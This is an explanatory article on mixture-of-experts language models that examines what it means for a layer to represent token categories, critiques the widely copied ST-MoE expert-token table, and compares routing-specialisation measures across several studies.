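# Where token categories are represented across the layers of mixture-of-experts language models

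## What does it mean to say that a layer represents a kind of token?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a selection function, called the router, that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters (the values set by training) without using all of them on every token.

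The strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now work this way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among these models on 3 December 2026. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 in which each token passes through 16 of a layer's 896 experts, plus two shared experts that process every token. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

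The router explicitly chooses experts for each token, so anyone who runs such a model can record those choices. Researchers have searched these records for signs that experts specialise, and a widely copied table from 2022 appears to show that they do, with colour words in one layer and names and numerals in the next. A claim based on this table that colours "are represented at layer 5" would be ambiguous, and evidence for one meaning of it may be irrelevant to another.

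### From token to prediction

A decoder-only model generates text from left to right. When it processes the token "blue" in "a clear blue", it first looks the token up in a table that holds one vector for each entry in its vocabulary. The vector for "blue", called its embedding, is the token's first hidden state. In Kimi K3, a hidden state is a list of 7,168 numbers, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

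Each layer then changes the list in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text (here "a" and "clear"), and a feed-forward network processes each position by itself. Both steps compute an update and add it to what is already there. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, the hidden state r at layer l becomes

r(l+1) = r(l) + Δr(attention) + Δr(feed-forward)

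This running sum is the residual stream.

In a sparse layer, experts do the feed-forward work. The router is usually a single matrix R with one row per expert. It takes the hidden state h, after attention and after a rescaling step called normalisation, and produces one score per expert:

s = Rh

The model keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights g, typically with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe a softmax over all the experts; some models take it over the selected ones alone. The output of the layer is the weighted sum

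y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

over the selected experts, where Eᵢ(h) is the vector that expert i computes from h. Every layer has its own pool, so expert 7 in one layer has nothing to do with expert 7 in the next.

Without correction, a model in training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. Developers therefore usually add load balancing, which pushes the model to spread tokens evenly across experts. This balancing can split a category between experts for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

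After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix to give each vocabulary entry a score, called a logit. A softmax then converts the logits into a probability for each possible next token. After "a clear blue", a good model gives "sky" a high probability.

### A layer with four experts

Real hidden states are too long to print, but three numbers are enough to show the mechanism. In this example, the hidden state of "blue" is (2, 0, 1) and that of "seven" is (0, 2, 1). The layer has four experts and uses two per token. The example omits normalisation.

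| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of R | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Score for "blue" | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Score for "seven" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

"Blue" goes to experts 1 and 3, and "seven" goes to experts 2 and 4. For both tokens, the two highest scores are 4 and 3, and a softmax over them gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Suppose expert 1 outputs (1, 0, 0), expert 2 outputs (0, 1, 0), and experts 3 and 4 both output (0, 0, 1). For "blue", the weighted sum is (0.73, 0, 0.27), and adding it changes the hidden state from (2, 0, 1) to (2.73, 0, 1.27). Suppose also that this is the last layer and the only possible next tokens are "sky", with the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0), and "days", with (0, 1, 0). Their logits after "blue" are then 2.73 and 0, so the model gives "sky" a probability of 94 per cent.

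To find out whether these hidden states represent colour, a researcher would probably train a linear probe, a small classifier separate from the model. The researcher collects hidden states h at one layer, labels each as a colour word or not, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for colour words and near 0 for the rest. Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Accuracy on examples not used for fitting shows how well a linear rule recovers the category from that layer. In this example, w = (1, −1, 0) and b = 0 work, giving 0.88 for "blue" and 0.12 for "seven". High accuracy needs careful interpretation because, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a probe can achieve it by memorising which words carry which label.

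Like the probe, the router is a linear function of the hidden state. Subtracting row 2 of R from row 1 gives (2, −2, 0), which points in the same direction as w. But a researcher fits the probe to a chosen label, while the router's rows are learned as the model trains on next-token prediction and load balancing.

### Four claims in one phrase

The claim that colour is represented at layer 5 may mean only that colour is *decodable* there, so that a probe can recover it from the hidden states. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) observes that much of the literature goes straight from that finding to the word "represents". The claim may instead be about *routing*, meaning that the router sends colour words to particular experts more often than those experts' overall share of tokens predicts. It may be about what the experts *write*, meaning that the updates they add to the residual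 stream carry information about colour. Or it may be about *use*, meaning that the model's predictions would change if that information disappeared.

All four claims are true of the toy layer. A probe separates the two words, they go to different experts, expert 1 adds to the colour coordinate, and blocking expert 1 lowers the probability of "sky" from 94 to 88 per cent. Small changes to the layer can make some of these claims false while leaving others true.

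First, suppose we replace the router's rows with (0, 0, 4), (0, 0, 3), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Both words have 1 as their third coordinate, so both now score 4, 3, 1 and 0 and go to experts 1 and 2. The hidden states have not changed, so the probe can still decode colour as well as before, but the routing record contains no sign of it.

The same thing can happen in trained models. The difference between two tokens' scores is R(h₁ − h₂), so similar hidden states must get similar scores, but very different hidden states can also get the same scores if R maps their difference to zero. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) compared pairs of tokens from web text in the middle layers of five models. They found that tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores, while tokens with dissimilar hidden states might or might not. The absence of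 colour experts is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks information about colour.

Now suppose the layer has its original router, but all four experts output (0, 0, 1) for every input. "Blue" still goes to experts 1 and 3 and "seven" to experts 2 and 4, so a table of routing frequencies would show a clean split between colours and numerals. But both words receive the same update, so the update carries no information about colour.

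Real models may come close to this case. Herbst and colleagues point out that selecting an expert doesn't guarantee that it affects the token, since its output may still be close to zero. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran all the experts of Grok-1, an open model from xAI, on the same six-word phrase. The experts' outputs were highly similar for every token, even though their weights had almost nothing in common. The result is suggestive at best because the phrase was so short, but where experts behave this way, it matters little which of them receives a colour word.

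A routing preference also need not be exclusive. An expert that receives most colour words may receive many other tokens too. Lasy and colleagues studied one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. On average, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups.

An expert can write information that the model doesn't use. If we return to the original experts and change the unembedding vector of "sky" to (0, 0, 1), expert 1 still adds 0.73 to the colour coordinate of "blue", and a probe on the output would find it. But this is the last layer, and neither continuation's logit depends on that coordinate any more, so blocking expert 1 doesn't change the prediction.

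To measure what an expert writes, researchers use direct logit attribution, which multiplies the expert's update by the unembedding matrix to show how it changes the logit of each possible next token. Normalisation makes this an approximation in a real model. In the unaltered toy layer, expert 1 contributes 0.73 to the logit of "sky". The method measures only the update's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers remove or alter it and check how the predictions change. Decoding and intervention can give conflicting evidence in trained language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between narrower and broader concepts were linearly decodable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carried the relation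 had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

The four claims do not form a hierarchy in which each implies those below it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. A model can also use colour without any difference in routing, if attention or a shared expert processes the colour information.

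Philosophers have asked which of these conditions should count as representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an influential proposal by Harding, which requires that a pattern of activations carry information about the property, that the system use this information for a given task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each requirement to a type of evidence: a probe finds the information, performance falls when the information is removed, and performance improves when the activations are corrected. The 2025 paper objects to the third requirement. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general.

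Tying representation to a task seems harmless for token categories, because the task is nearly always next-token prediction. Routing is harder to fit into this scheme. A router that separates "blue" from "seven" uses the difference within the model to choose which weights to run, whether or not the final prediction depends on that difference.

A representation is hard to tie to one layer because the residual stream is a running sum. Information that enters at layer 2 normally remains at layer 5 unless something cancels it, so a probe can succeed at every depth. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes an extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A probe told two tasks apart with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers because the tasks used different vocabularies, while an intervention had its largest single-layer effect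 at layer 5. The probe's success at layer 5 gave no reason to single that layer out. A claim that a layer writes information is more specific, since it concerns what that layer adds.

### Categories that the token settles, and categories that it does not

"Seven" and "7" are almost always numerals, so the token alone is enough to identify the category. For some other words, the category depends on context. "Brown" may be a surname or a colour, "May" a month, a first name or a verb, and "Rose" a name, a flower or the past tense of "rise". "One" is a numeral in "one apple" and a pronoun in "one never knows". Capital letters help, since "brown" and "Brown" usually have separate vocabulary entries.

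The distinction matters because a token-fixed category is already available in a decoder-only model's embedding, before any layer has run. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear classifiers could easily recover the identity of the input token in the earliest layers, and a classifier that can identify the token can also identify any category the token determines. With a few hundred distinct words and several thousand dimensions, a linear probe can in practice fit any assignment of labels to those words, even an arbitrary one. A probe's success in identifying numerals at layer 1 is therefore unsurprising.

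When a token's category depends on context, the model has to compute it. The embedding of "Brown" is the same vector in "Mr Brown" and in "Dark Brown" on a paint tin, so neither a probe nor a router can distinguish the two uses from the embedding alone. The vectors can differ only after attention has added information from the neighbouring words, although some recent models also look up short runs of tokens in a table, which adds a little context earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the hidden state as depending on both the token and its context, in proportions that change with depth.

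Sometimes a token's hidden state lacks the information needed to categorize it, because each position in a decoder-only model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If one text begins "Brown won the election" and another begins "Brown suits you", the hidden states at "Brown" are identical in every layer, because the model has received the same input up to that point. If a researcher uses the whole sentence to give the two tokens different labels, a probe cannot distinguish them from those hidden states.

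### Words, tokens and layer numbers

A word may be split into several tokens, depending on the model's vocabulary. The vocabularies of recent models in Raschka's gallery have about 115,000 to 248,000 entries. "Blue" will normally have its own entry, but "turquoise" might be one token in one vocabulary and two or three in another. At the first piece, the model has not yet received the rest of the word, so the state at the last piece is likely to reflect the colour best, once attention has brought in information from the earlier pieces. Studies that label every piece can therefore get different results from studies that label only the last, even on the same model. Years raise the same problem, since "1987" may be one token or several groups of digits. Each group is a numeral by itself, but its role as part of a year depends on the context.

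Layer numbers need the same caution. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. The first is dense, meaning it has one ordinary feed-forward network and no router. The fifth layer in the stack is layer 5 if we count every layer from one, but layer 4 if we count only sparse layers, as Lo and colleagues do when they list 27 for DeepSeekMoE. Other models begin with three dense layers, and program code often counts from zero. GLM-5.4, announced in November 2026, runs its layers 27 to 54 twice, so each token goes through 106 steps in 78 distinct layers, and "layer 30" occurs at two depths.

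Even within one layer, a token's hidden state can be measured at several points. The router uses the state after attention and before the experts, while a probe on the layer's output uses a state that already includes the experts' updates, so two results "at layer 5" may concern different vectors. Kimi K3 adds a further complication because it replaces the plain running sum with a weighted mix. It groups its layers into eight blocks. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* explains that before an attention or expert step, the model uses learned weights to combine the current block's running total with stored summaries of earlier blocks and the original embedding. An early block's output can therefore have more weight in the input to a late layer than it had in the layers between.

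## Where does the idea that colours, names and numerals sit in particular layers come from?

The idea goes back to one table near the end of *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper mainly about making sparse models train more reliably. The table lists tokens that individual experts received. A list headed "visual descriptions" has the position "Layer 0", and lists of verbs, proper names and numbers have the position "Layer 1".

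Two earlier papers had printed similar lists, and they help to show what was new in the 2022 table.

### The first lists of experts' tokens

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trained a model to translate English into French. It was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. An encoder read the English sentence and a decoder produced the French one. Each had a single sparse layer, with 2,048 experts in the largest version.

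For three of the encoder's experts, the researchers ranked the tokens in a training batch by the weight the router gave the expert, then listed the top tokens with their neighbouring words. Expert 381 had words such as "researchers" and "innovation", and expert 2004 had "rapid", "swift" and "quick". Expert 752 had the word "a" in phrases like "plays a critical" and "play a leading", so the router's choice seems to have depended on context as well as the word. The researchers concluded that experts become highly specialised by syntax, meaning or both. But three experts are a tiny sample of 2,048, and ranking by weight shows each expert at its most consistent. The encoder also had only one sparse layer, so the lists could not show differences between layers.

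In *BASE Layers*, Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) studied a decoder-only transformer, the same general design as today's chatbots. It had 24 ordinary blocks and, halfway up, one sparse layer of 128 experts, which sent each token to a single expert. For 21 of the experts, they listed the five input tokens most often sent to that expert. Expert 42 had "two", "50", "1", "80" and "000". Expert 5 had "year", "years", "billion", "million" and "tonnes". Other experts had possessives, forms of "be" or fragments of words, but none of the 21 lists was about colour.

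The design of this layer suggests how such clusters form. Each expert e has a vector w, and its score for a hidden state h is the product h·w. The layer outputs

h + σ(h·w) f(h)

where f(h) is the expert's own computation and σ is again the logistic function. If f(h) improves the prediction for a token, training increases h·w, which moves w towards that token's hidden state. Tokens with similar hidden states then get higher scores from the same expert, and the expert gets more practice on them. Lewis and colleagues suggested that the tokens in a cluster may have similar continuations. "Two" and "50", for instance, can both precede a plural noun.

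They described the signals behind these choices as fairly superficial, but said that for many other experts the choice depended on longer context and was harder to display. They also thought that simpler methods might work. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) tested one that uses a fixed rule to assign each vocabulary entry to an expert before training. When they changed only the routing in the BASE code, they got better results than BASE throughout training, in models with 4.5 billion parameters. A version with three sparse layers and random assignments did slightly better still. In that version, "blue" and "yellow" were no more likely to share an expert than any other two words, so a model can perform well without experts for recognisable categories. But the advantage of fixed routing may depend on the setting. When Zoph and colleagues routed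 tokens by their word embeddings alone, their model got worse.

### How Zoph and colleagues traced tokens

The 2022 study's model, ST-MoE-L, was an encoder-decoder transformer with 4.1 billion parameters. The encoder and decoder each had six sparse layers of 32 experts, so the study could compare several layers.

An encoder, unlike a decoder-only model, lets every position attend to the whole input, including later words. In "Brown suits you", the hidden state at "Brown" can therefore reflect the two words after it.

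The model was also trained to fill gaps in text rather than to predict running text. The researchers removed short stretches from web text and put a numbered marker, called a sentinel token, in each gap. For example, "I went to the store to buy milk" might become "I went to <1> to buy <2>". The encoder received this version, and the decoder had to produce "<1> the store <2> milk".

Zoph and colleagues passed a batch of tokens through the trained model and checked by hand which experts received them at each layer. They reported, with examples, that some encoder experts mainly processed punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers.

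### What the lists contain

The claim about colours, names and numerals is based on four short lists. The counts below treat each printed string as one token.

| Heading in *ST-MoE* | Position | Tokens printed | Clear matches | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual descriptions (colour, spatial position) | Layer 0 | 22 | 3 colour names; 5 uses of "dark" or "bright"; 7 spatial words | 7, including "her", "know" and "mama" |
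| Verbs | Layer 1 | 24 | 24 words that can be verbs | None |
| Proper names | Layer 1 | 32 | 7 apparently whole names | 16 longer fragments, 7 single letters, "GT" and "Now" |
| Counting and numbers | Layer 1 | 22 | 10 numerals or number words | 6 pronouns; "Some", "few" and "each"; "after", "dead" and "lower" |

The only colour names in this expert's list are "blue", which appears twice, and "yellow". Words for position, such as "upper", "outer" and "inner", are more than twice as common, so "colour expert" is a poor name for it even judging by this list.

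Some strings in the list of names may be fragments of longer words. "Mart" appears four times and could be the start of "Martin", "Martha" or "Martian". The encoder could use the next token to tell these apart, but a reader of the table can't. "Ken" may also be a fragment, since the caption gives "Kenneth" as an example of a name that the model splits. All 32 strings begin with a capital letter, so "pieces of capitalised words" would describe the list at least as well as "proper names".

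In the number list, the pronouns are "I" three times, "we" twice and "who" once, though some of the "I"s may be Roman numerals. Ten of the 22 words clearly express number or quantity, and adding "Some", "few" and "each" makes 13.

The lists are still some evidence of specialisation, if the printed tokens are typical of what each expert received. Colour names are rare in ordinary text, so three in 22 is probably well above their usual share, and the verb list is hard to dismiss. But the lists don't show what share of all the colour words in the batch went to this expert. The printed list could look the same if the batch contained 100 colour words and 97 of them went to other experts.

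Zoph and colleagues say they picked the examples from among "many examples without a clear semantic or syntactic specialization". The encoder had 192 experts in its sparse layers, and the table contains 11 lists. Among so many experts, a few may seem to have a theme by chance.

### What "Layer 0" and "Layer 1" refer to

The same table gives more than one position for three other kinds of token. It lists experts for punctuation at Layers 2 and 6, for conjunctions and articles at Layers 3 and 6, and for sentinel tokens at Layers 1, 4 and 6. The authors found at least one sentinel-token expert in every layer. So a single position for colours may mean only that the authors printed a single example. They didn't report a search for colour words at the other five layers, or for names and numerals outside Layer 1.

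The layer numbering is also inconsistent. The encoder has six sparse layers, which another table in the paper numbers from 1 to 6, but the table of token lists includes both a Layer 0 and a Layer 6. Six consecutively numbered layers can't include both, so at least one label must be a mistake or follow a different convention. If the visual list is numbered from zero and the others from one, the colours, names and numbers all came from the same layer.

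Even if Layer 0 and Layer 1 are consecutive sparse layers, three ordinary blocks separate them, because ST-MoE replaces only every fourth feed-forward network with experts. Each of these blocks has attention and a dense feed-forward network. ST-MoE-L also has an extra dense network beside each sparse layer, so a hidden state goes through four attention steps and four dense networks between one set of experts and the next router. The dense networks have no routers, so the study did not record how they process different kinds of token.

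Of the four meanings of "represented", the lists give direct evidence only about routing, and that evidence consists of examples rather than measurements. They also imply a little about decoding, because a router can separate verbs from other words only if its input differs between them. But the embedding of a word like "yellow" or "Seven" already contains such a difference. Zoph and colleagues didn't train probes on the hidden states, measure what the experts wrote to the residual stream, or block an expert to see whether the predictions changed.

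### Sentinel tokens, the one category with numbers

For sentinel tokens, the researchers did measure how widely the router spread a category. They used entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of sentinel tokens that go to expert i. If one expert receives all of them, H is 0. If all 32 experts receive equal shares, H is ln 32, or about 3.5.

An entropy H is easier to read as an effective number of experts, e^H, which is the number of equally used experts that would give the same entropy. For example, two experts that each receive half the tokens have an entropy of 0.69 and an effective number of 2. The entropies in the following table come from Zoph and colleagues, and the effective numbers are calculated from them.

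| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder entropy | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Encoder effective experts | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Decoder entropy | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Decoder effective experts | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the encoder, the router sent sentinel tokens to the equivalent of nine experts in the first sparse layer and about three in the last. These figures are much better evidence of specialisation than the printed lists because they cover every sentinel token in the sample, but they don't show whether those experts also received other tokens.

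Sentinel tokens are an unusual category, though, because they exist only for the gap-filling task. Each has its own vocabulary entry, so the model can identify one without context, yet their routing was most concentrated in the last sparse layer. This is a reason not to infer from the early positions of colours and names that simple categories generally come first.

### Why the decoder looked different

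The decoder spread sentinel tokens almost evenly, over the equivalent of about 30 of its 32 experts. Zoph and colleagues also found no meaningful specialisation by syntax or meaning in the decoder. They suspected that the training task and their load balancing together caused this.

During training, they divided each batch into groups and encouraged an even spread within every group. They did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

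α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. The constant α was 0.01, small enough that prediction remained the main objective. When an expert receives too many tokens, its fᵢ is large, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering the router's probabilities for that expert.

A group had 2,048 tokens in the encoder but only 456 in the decoder, an average of 64 tokens per expert compared with about 14. The decoder's text was also less varied. It consisted of the missing fragments and the sentinel tokens that marked them, so sentinel tokens made up a larger proportion of it. The researchers reasoned that experts had less to specialise in because each group contained fewer kinds of token.

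If a quarter of the tokens in a group were sentinels, a perfectly even load would require at least eight of the 32 experts to process them, which is far short of 30. Balancing alone would explain the decoder's result only if nearly all its tokens were sentinels. The lack of variety may explain the rest. Zoph and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and called for more research on how the architecture and the training task interact.

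The BASE model gives their explanation some support. It was also a decoder, but it was trained on running text, and some of its experts clearly specialised in numbers, possessives and verbs. The two models differed in other ways, including load balancing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training task, but BASE does show that decoders can have specialised experts. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) notes hints of syntactic specialisation in Mixtral, a later decoder-only model, but adds that nobody had yet studied this systematically across models.

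### Several languages, but no language experts

Zoph and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of the model trained on many languages. They again found encoder experts for sentinel tokens, numbers, proper names, and conjunctions and articles, but none that specialised in a language. One expert received "for" and its French equivalent "pour", along with Chinese and Japanese function words.

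Load balancing can explain why the experts did not specialise by language. A group usually contained two to four sequences, each in one language. If all four were in French and only one expert handled French, that expert would receive every token in the group and the other 31 would receive none. The load-balancing penalty discourages such uneven routing, so every expert has to process tokens from every language. Balancing the load over the whole batch instead usually worsened both the balance and the model's performance.

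The multilingual results provide little support for the claim about layers. They add a second set of examples for names and numbers, but the published table has no list for colours and does not show which layer any list comes from.

### How "visual descriptions" became "colours"

Later in 2022, three of the *ST-MoE* researchers brought the table to a wider audience in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022), which reprinted it with some rows shortened. Their summary lists "colors" next to numbers, proper names and verbs. It leaves out the spatial words, which outnumber colour names in the list itself, and the warning about how the researchers had selected the examples.

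The review dropped the last 12 strings from the original list of names, including "Dou", "Ga", "Q" and "Ko". This made the category look cleaner, because whole names made up 7 of the 20 remaining strings, compared with 7 of the original 32.

The review also reprinted eight of the BASE lists, apparently with the wrong caption. The caption describes experts for punctuation, visual descriptions and proper names, which are the headings from *ST-MoE*. None of the eight lists is about visual descriptions, so a reader who relied on the caption would wrongly think that two independent studies had found an expert for them.

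Fedus and colleagues warned that a list of tokens can miss finer kinds of specialisation, because attention has already mixed in information from the surrounding text by the time a token reaches a router. They also kept the distinction between encoder and decoder, as did Grootendorst in *A Visual Guide to Mixture of Experts (MoE)*, a popular introduction that reproduces the table. Neither the review nor the guide states that colours belong to one layer and names to the next. A reader can easily get that impression from the table, which has one position for visual descriptions and another for names and numbers.

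## How does routing vary with token category from layer to layer in decoder-only models?

In decoder-only models, the experts a token is routed to depend moderately on its category. Researchers have shown this for parts of speech, individual words and languages, but they disagree about which layers show it most. Most of their results are counts over thousands of tokens, whereas the *ST-MoE* table had only examples. Researchers can still reach very different conclusions from the same counts if they score them differently.

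### From counts to scores

Suppose a sparse layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. A researcher runs 1,000 tokens through the layer, 100 of which are numerals, and gets these counts:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Other tokens | 550 | 60 | 145 | 145 | 900 |
| All tokens | 600 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 1,000 |
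| Share of numerals | 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of all tokens | 60% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| Lift | 0.83 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |

An expert's share of a category is the fraction of the category's tokens that it receives. Expert 1 has the largest share of the numerals, 50 per cent, which is twice what an even spread would give. But it also receives 60 per cent of all tokens, so numerals actually go there a little less often than other tokens do. Lift corrects for this by dividing the expert's share of the category by its share of all tokens:

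lift = P(expert | category) / P(expert)

Expert 2 receives fewer numerals than expert 1, but its lift of 4 means it is the one that numerals go to unusually often. Even so, 60 of its 100 tokens are not numerals.

Routing entropy, the measure of spread that Zoph and colleagues used for sentinel tokens, is 1.01 for the numerals, equivalent to about 2.8 equally used experts. It is 1.11 for all tokens, or 3.0 experts, and would be 1.39 for an even spread over four experts. Relative to an even spread, the numerals look mildly concentrated, and about three-quarters of that concentration reflects how unevenly the layer uses its experts in general.

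Mutual information combines the whole table into one number:

I = Σ P(expert, category) ln [P(expert, category) / (P(expert) P(category))]

The fraction in square brackets is the lift. If every category spreads over the experts in the same way, all the lifts are 1 and I is 0. I is largest when each expert receives tokens of only one category, and it then equals the entropy of the categories. In this example I is 0.042 and the maximum is 0.325, so learning which expert received a token removes about 13 per cent of the uncertainty about whether it is a numeral. The percentage is easier to compare between studies than the raw value, because the maximum depends on how many categories there are and how common each one is.

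### Experts that receive a lot of everything

Busy experts are a practical problem in trained models too. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which uses six of the 64 experts in each sparse layer for each token, plus two shared ones. They called an expert specialised in a kind of text, such as English books or French questions, if it received well over 9.4 per cent (6/64) of that text's tokens, the share each expert would get from an even spread. Only a few experts qualified for each kind of text, and very few experts handled more than half of the routing decisions.

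That baseline assumes that every expert receives the same share of tokens. An expert that received 30 per cent of the tokens in every category, including English and French, would count as specialised in each, although its lift would always be 1.

Chaudhari and colleagues also found that the model's predictions depended mostly on the expert with the highest weight. When the model used only that expert, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by just 5 per cent. In some layers, the hidden state with one expert's output had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the hidden state that included all six. The similarity is weaker evidence than the perplexity, since both hidden states contain the same residual stream and would be alike whatever the experts added. If one expert does matter most, a count that treats all six equally overweights the other five.

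Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that are heavily used whatever the subject. They gave three models multiple-choice exam questions from nine domains, including mathematics, the humanities and law. At each layer, they averaged the weight that the router gave to each expert and identified those that ranked near the top in more than 80 per cent of the domains. Of these, they called the ones with the best combinations of high and stable rank a "standing committee". The table shows the percentage of total routing weight that these committees received.

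| Model | Experts per layer | Committee size | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 1–3 | 14.5% (layer 5) | 44.0% (layer 16) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 1–4 | 20.4% (layer 16) | 70.5% (layer 19) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 1–5 | 14.2% (layer 48) | 67.0% (layer 33) |

The figures do not rise or fall steadily with depth. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, the committee received 24 per cent of the weight at layer 10, 61 per cent at layer 11 and 22 per cent at layer 12, mainly because it had three members at layer 11 and only one at layers 10 and 12.

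By default, though, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, so the same experts would probably appear in every domain even if routing depended entirely on the token. This may be why their result for OLMoE conflicts with an earlier one. In *OLMoE*, the paper that introduced the model, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) counted all the tokens in a sample of web text and found that the model used its experts much more evenly.

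A further test on web text in ten languages also found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But in the 14 layers with published results for both kinds of text, only 8 of the 28 experts in the web-text committees were also in the exam committees. An expert's overall share of tokens therefore depends on the text, and a fair calculation of lift must take both shares from the same text.

The model does seem to depend on the committees. The paper's main text reports results for three layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and blocking a committee at any one of them reduced correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. But the researchers did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts that were used just as heavily, so the drop may only show that a layer needs its most heavily weighted experts.

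### Parts of speech in six models

The broadest comparison of token categories is *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, in which Antoine, Béchet and Langlais ran 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) through six models. They gave each token the part of speech of the word it came from, so both pieces of "humanities" counted as nouns.

For each part of speech at each layer, they ranked the experts by how many of its tokens each one received. They then calculated the combined share of the top experts, counting as many as the model uses for one token. Mixtral uses two of its eight experts per token, so its figure is the combined share of the two busiest, and an even spread would give 25 per cent. The table gives the average over all layers for four categories, with the highest single-layer value in brackets.

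| Model | Even spread | Numerals | Proper nouns | Adjectives | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX (4 of 16) | 25.0% | 49.8 (58.9) | 50.6 (59.2) | 47.6 (60.0) | 66.3 (80.6) |
| Mixtral (2 of 8) | 25.0% | 48.9 (69.9) | 42.4 (66.3) | 42.6 (59.4) | 63.3 (82.0) |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (2 of 16) | 12.5% | 50.2 (68.3) | 49.6 (64.9) | 39.4 (58.4) | 64.2 (84.5) |
| DeepSeekMoE (6 of 64) | 9.4% | 48.8 (57.9) | 43.6 (53.0) | 36.1 (45.7) | 62.2 (75.5) |
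| Qwen1.5-MoE (4 of 60) | 6.7% | 43.5 (54.5) | 36.0 (51.8) | 32.5 (43.8) | 57.1 (73.9) |
| OLMoE (8 of 64) | 12.5% | 51.2 (61.8) | 47.9 (56.6) | 43.3 (57.1) | 65.2 (72.8) |

Every figure is far above an even spread, but busy experts can distort this comparison. If a few experts received half of all tokens, every category would score about 50 per cent. Differences between categories within one model are better evidence, because they would disappear if all categories spread over the experts in the same way. In all six models, punctuation is the most concentrated of the four categories, and numerals are more concentrated than adjectives.

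Antoine and colleagues also used a measure that allows for busy experts. They compared the mix of parts of speech that each expert received with the mix in the whole sample, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. The average of these divergences, weighted by each expert's share of tokens, is the mutual information between expert and part of speech. The published averages are unweighted and cover all layers, and they range from 0.21 for DBRX and 0.23 for Mixtral to 0.53 for OLMoE and 0.73 for Qwen1.5-MoE. The maximum mutual information for this sample, calculated from its part-of-speech counts, is about 2.3. Knowing one expert that a token was routed to at one layer therefore removes roughly 9 to 31 per cent of the uncertainty about its part of speech.

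The figures in the same paper are much higher for whole routing paths. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from its experts at all layers combined. It was right for 75 per cent of tokens in OLMoE and up to 89 per cent in Phi-3.5-MoE. Always guessing "noun", the most common label, would be right for 18 per cent. These predictions combine evidence from 16 to 40 layers, so they don't show that any single layer separates parts of speech this well. The researchers got a higher accuracy, 91 per cent, by ignoring the model and choosing each word's most common part of speech, so a path could be informative simply because it helps to identify the word.

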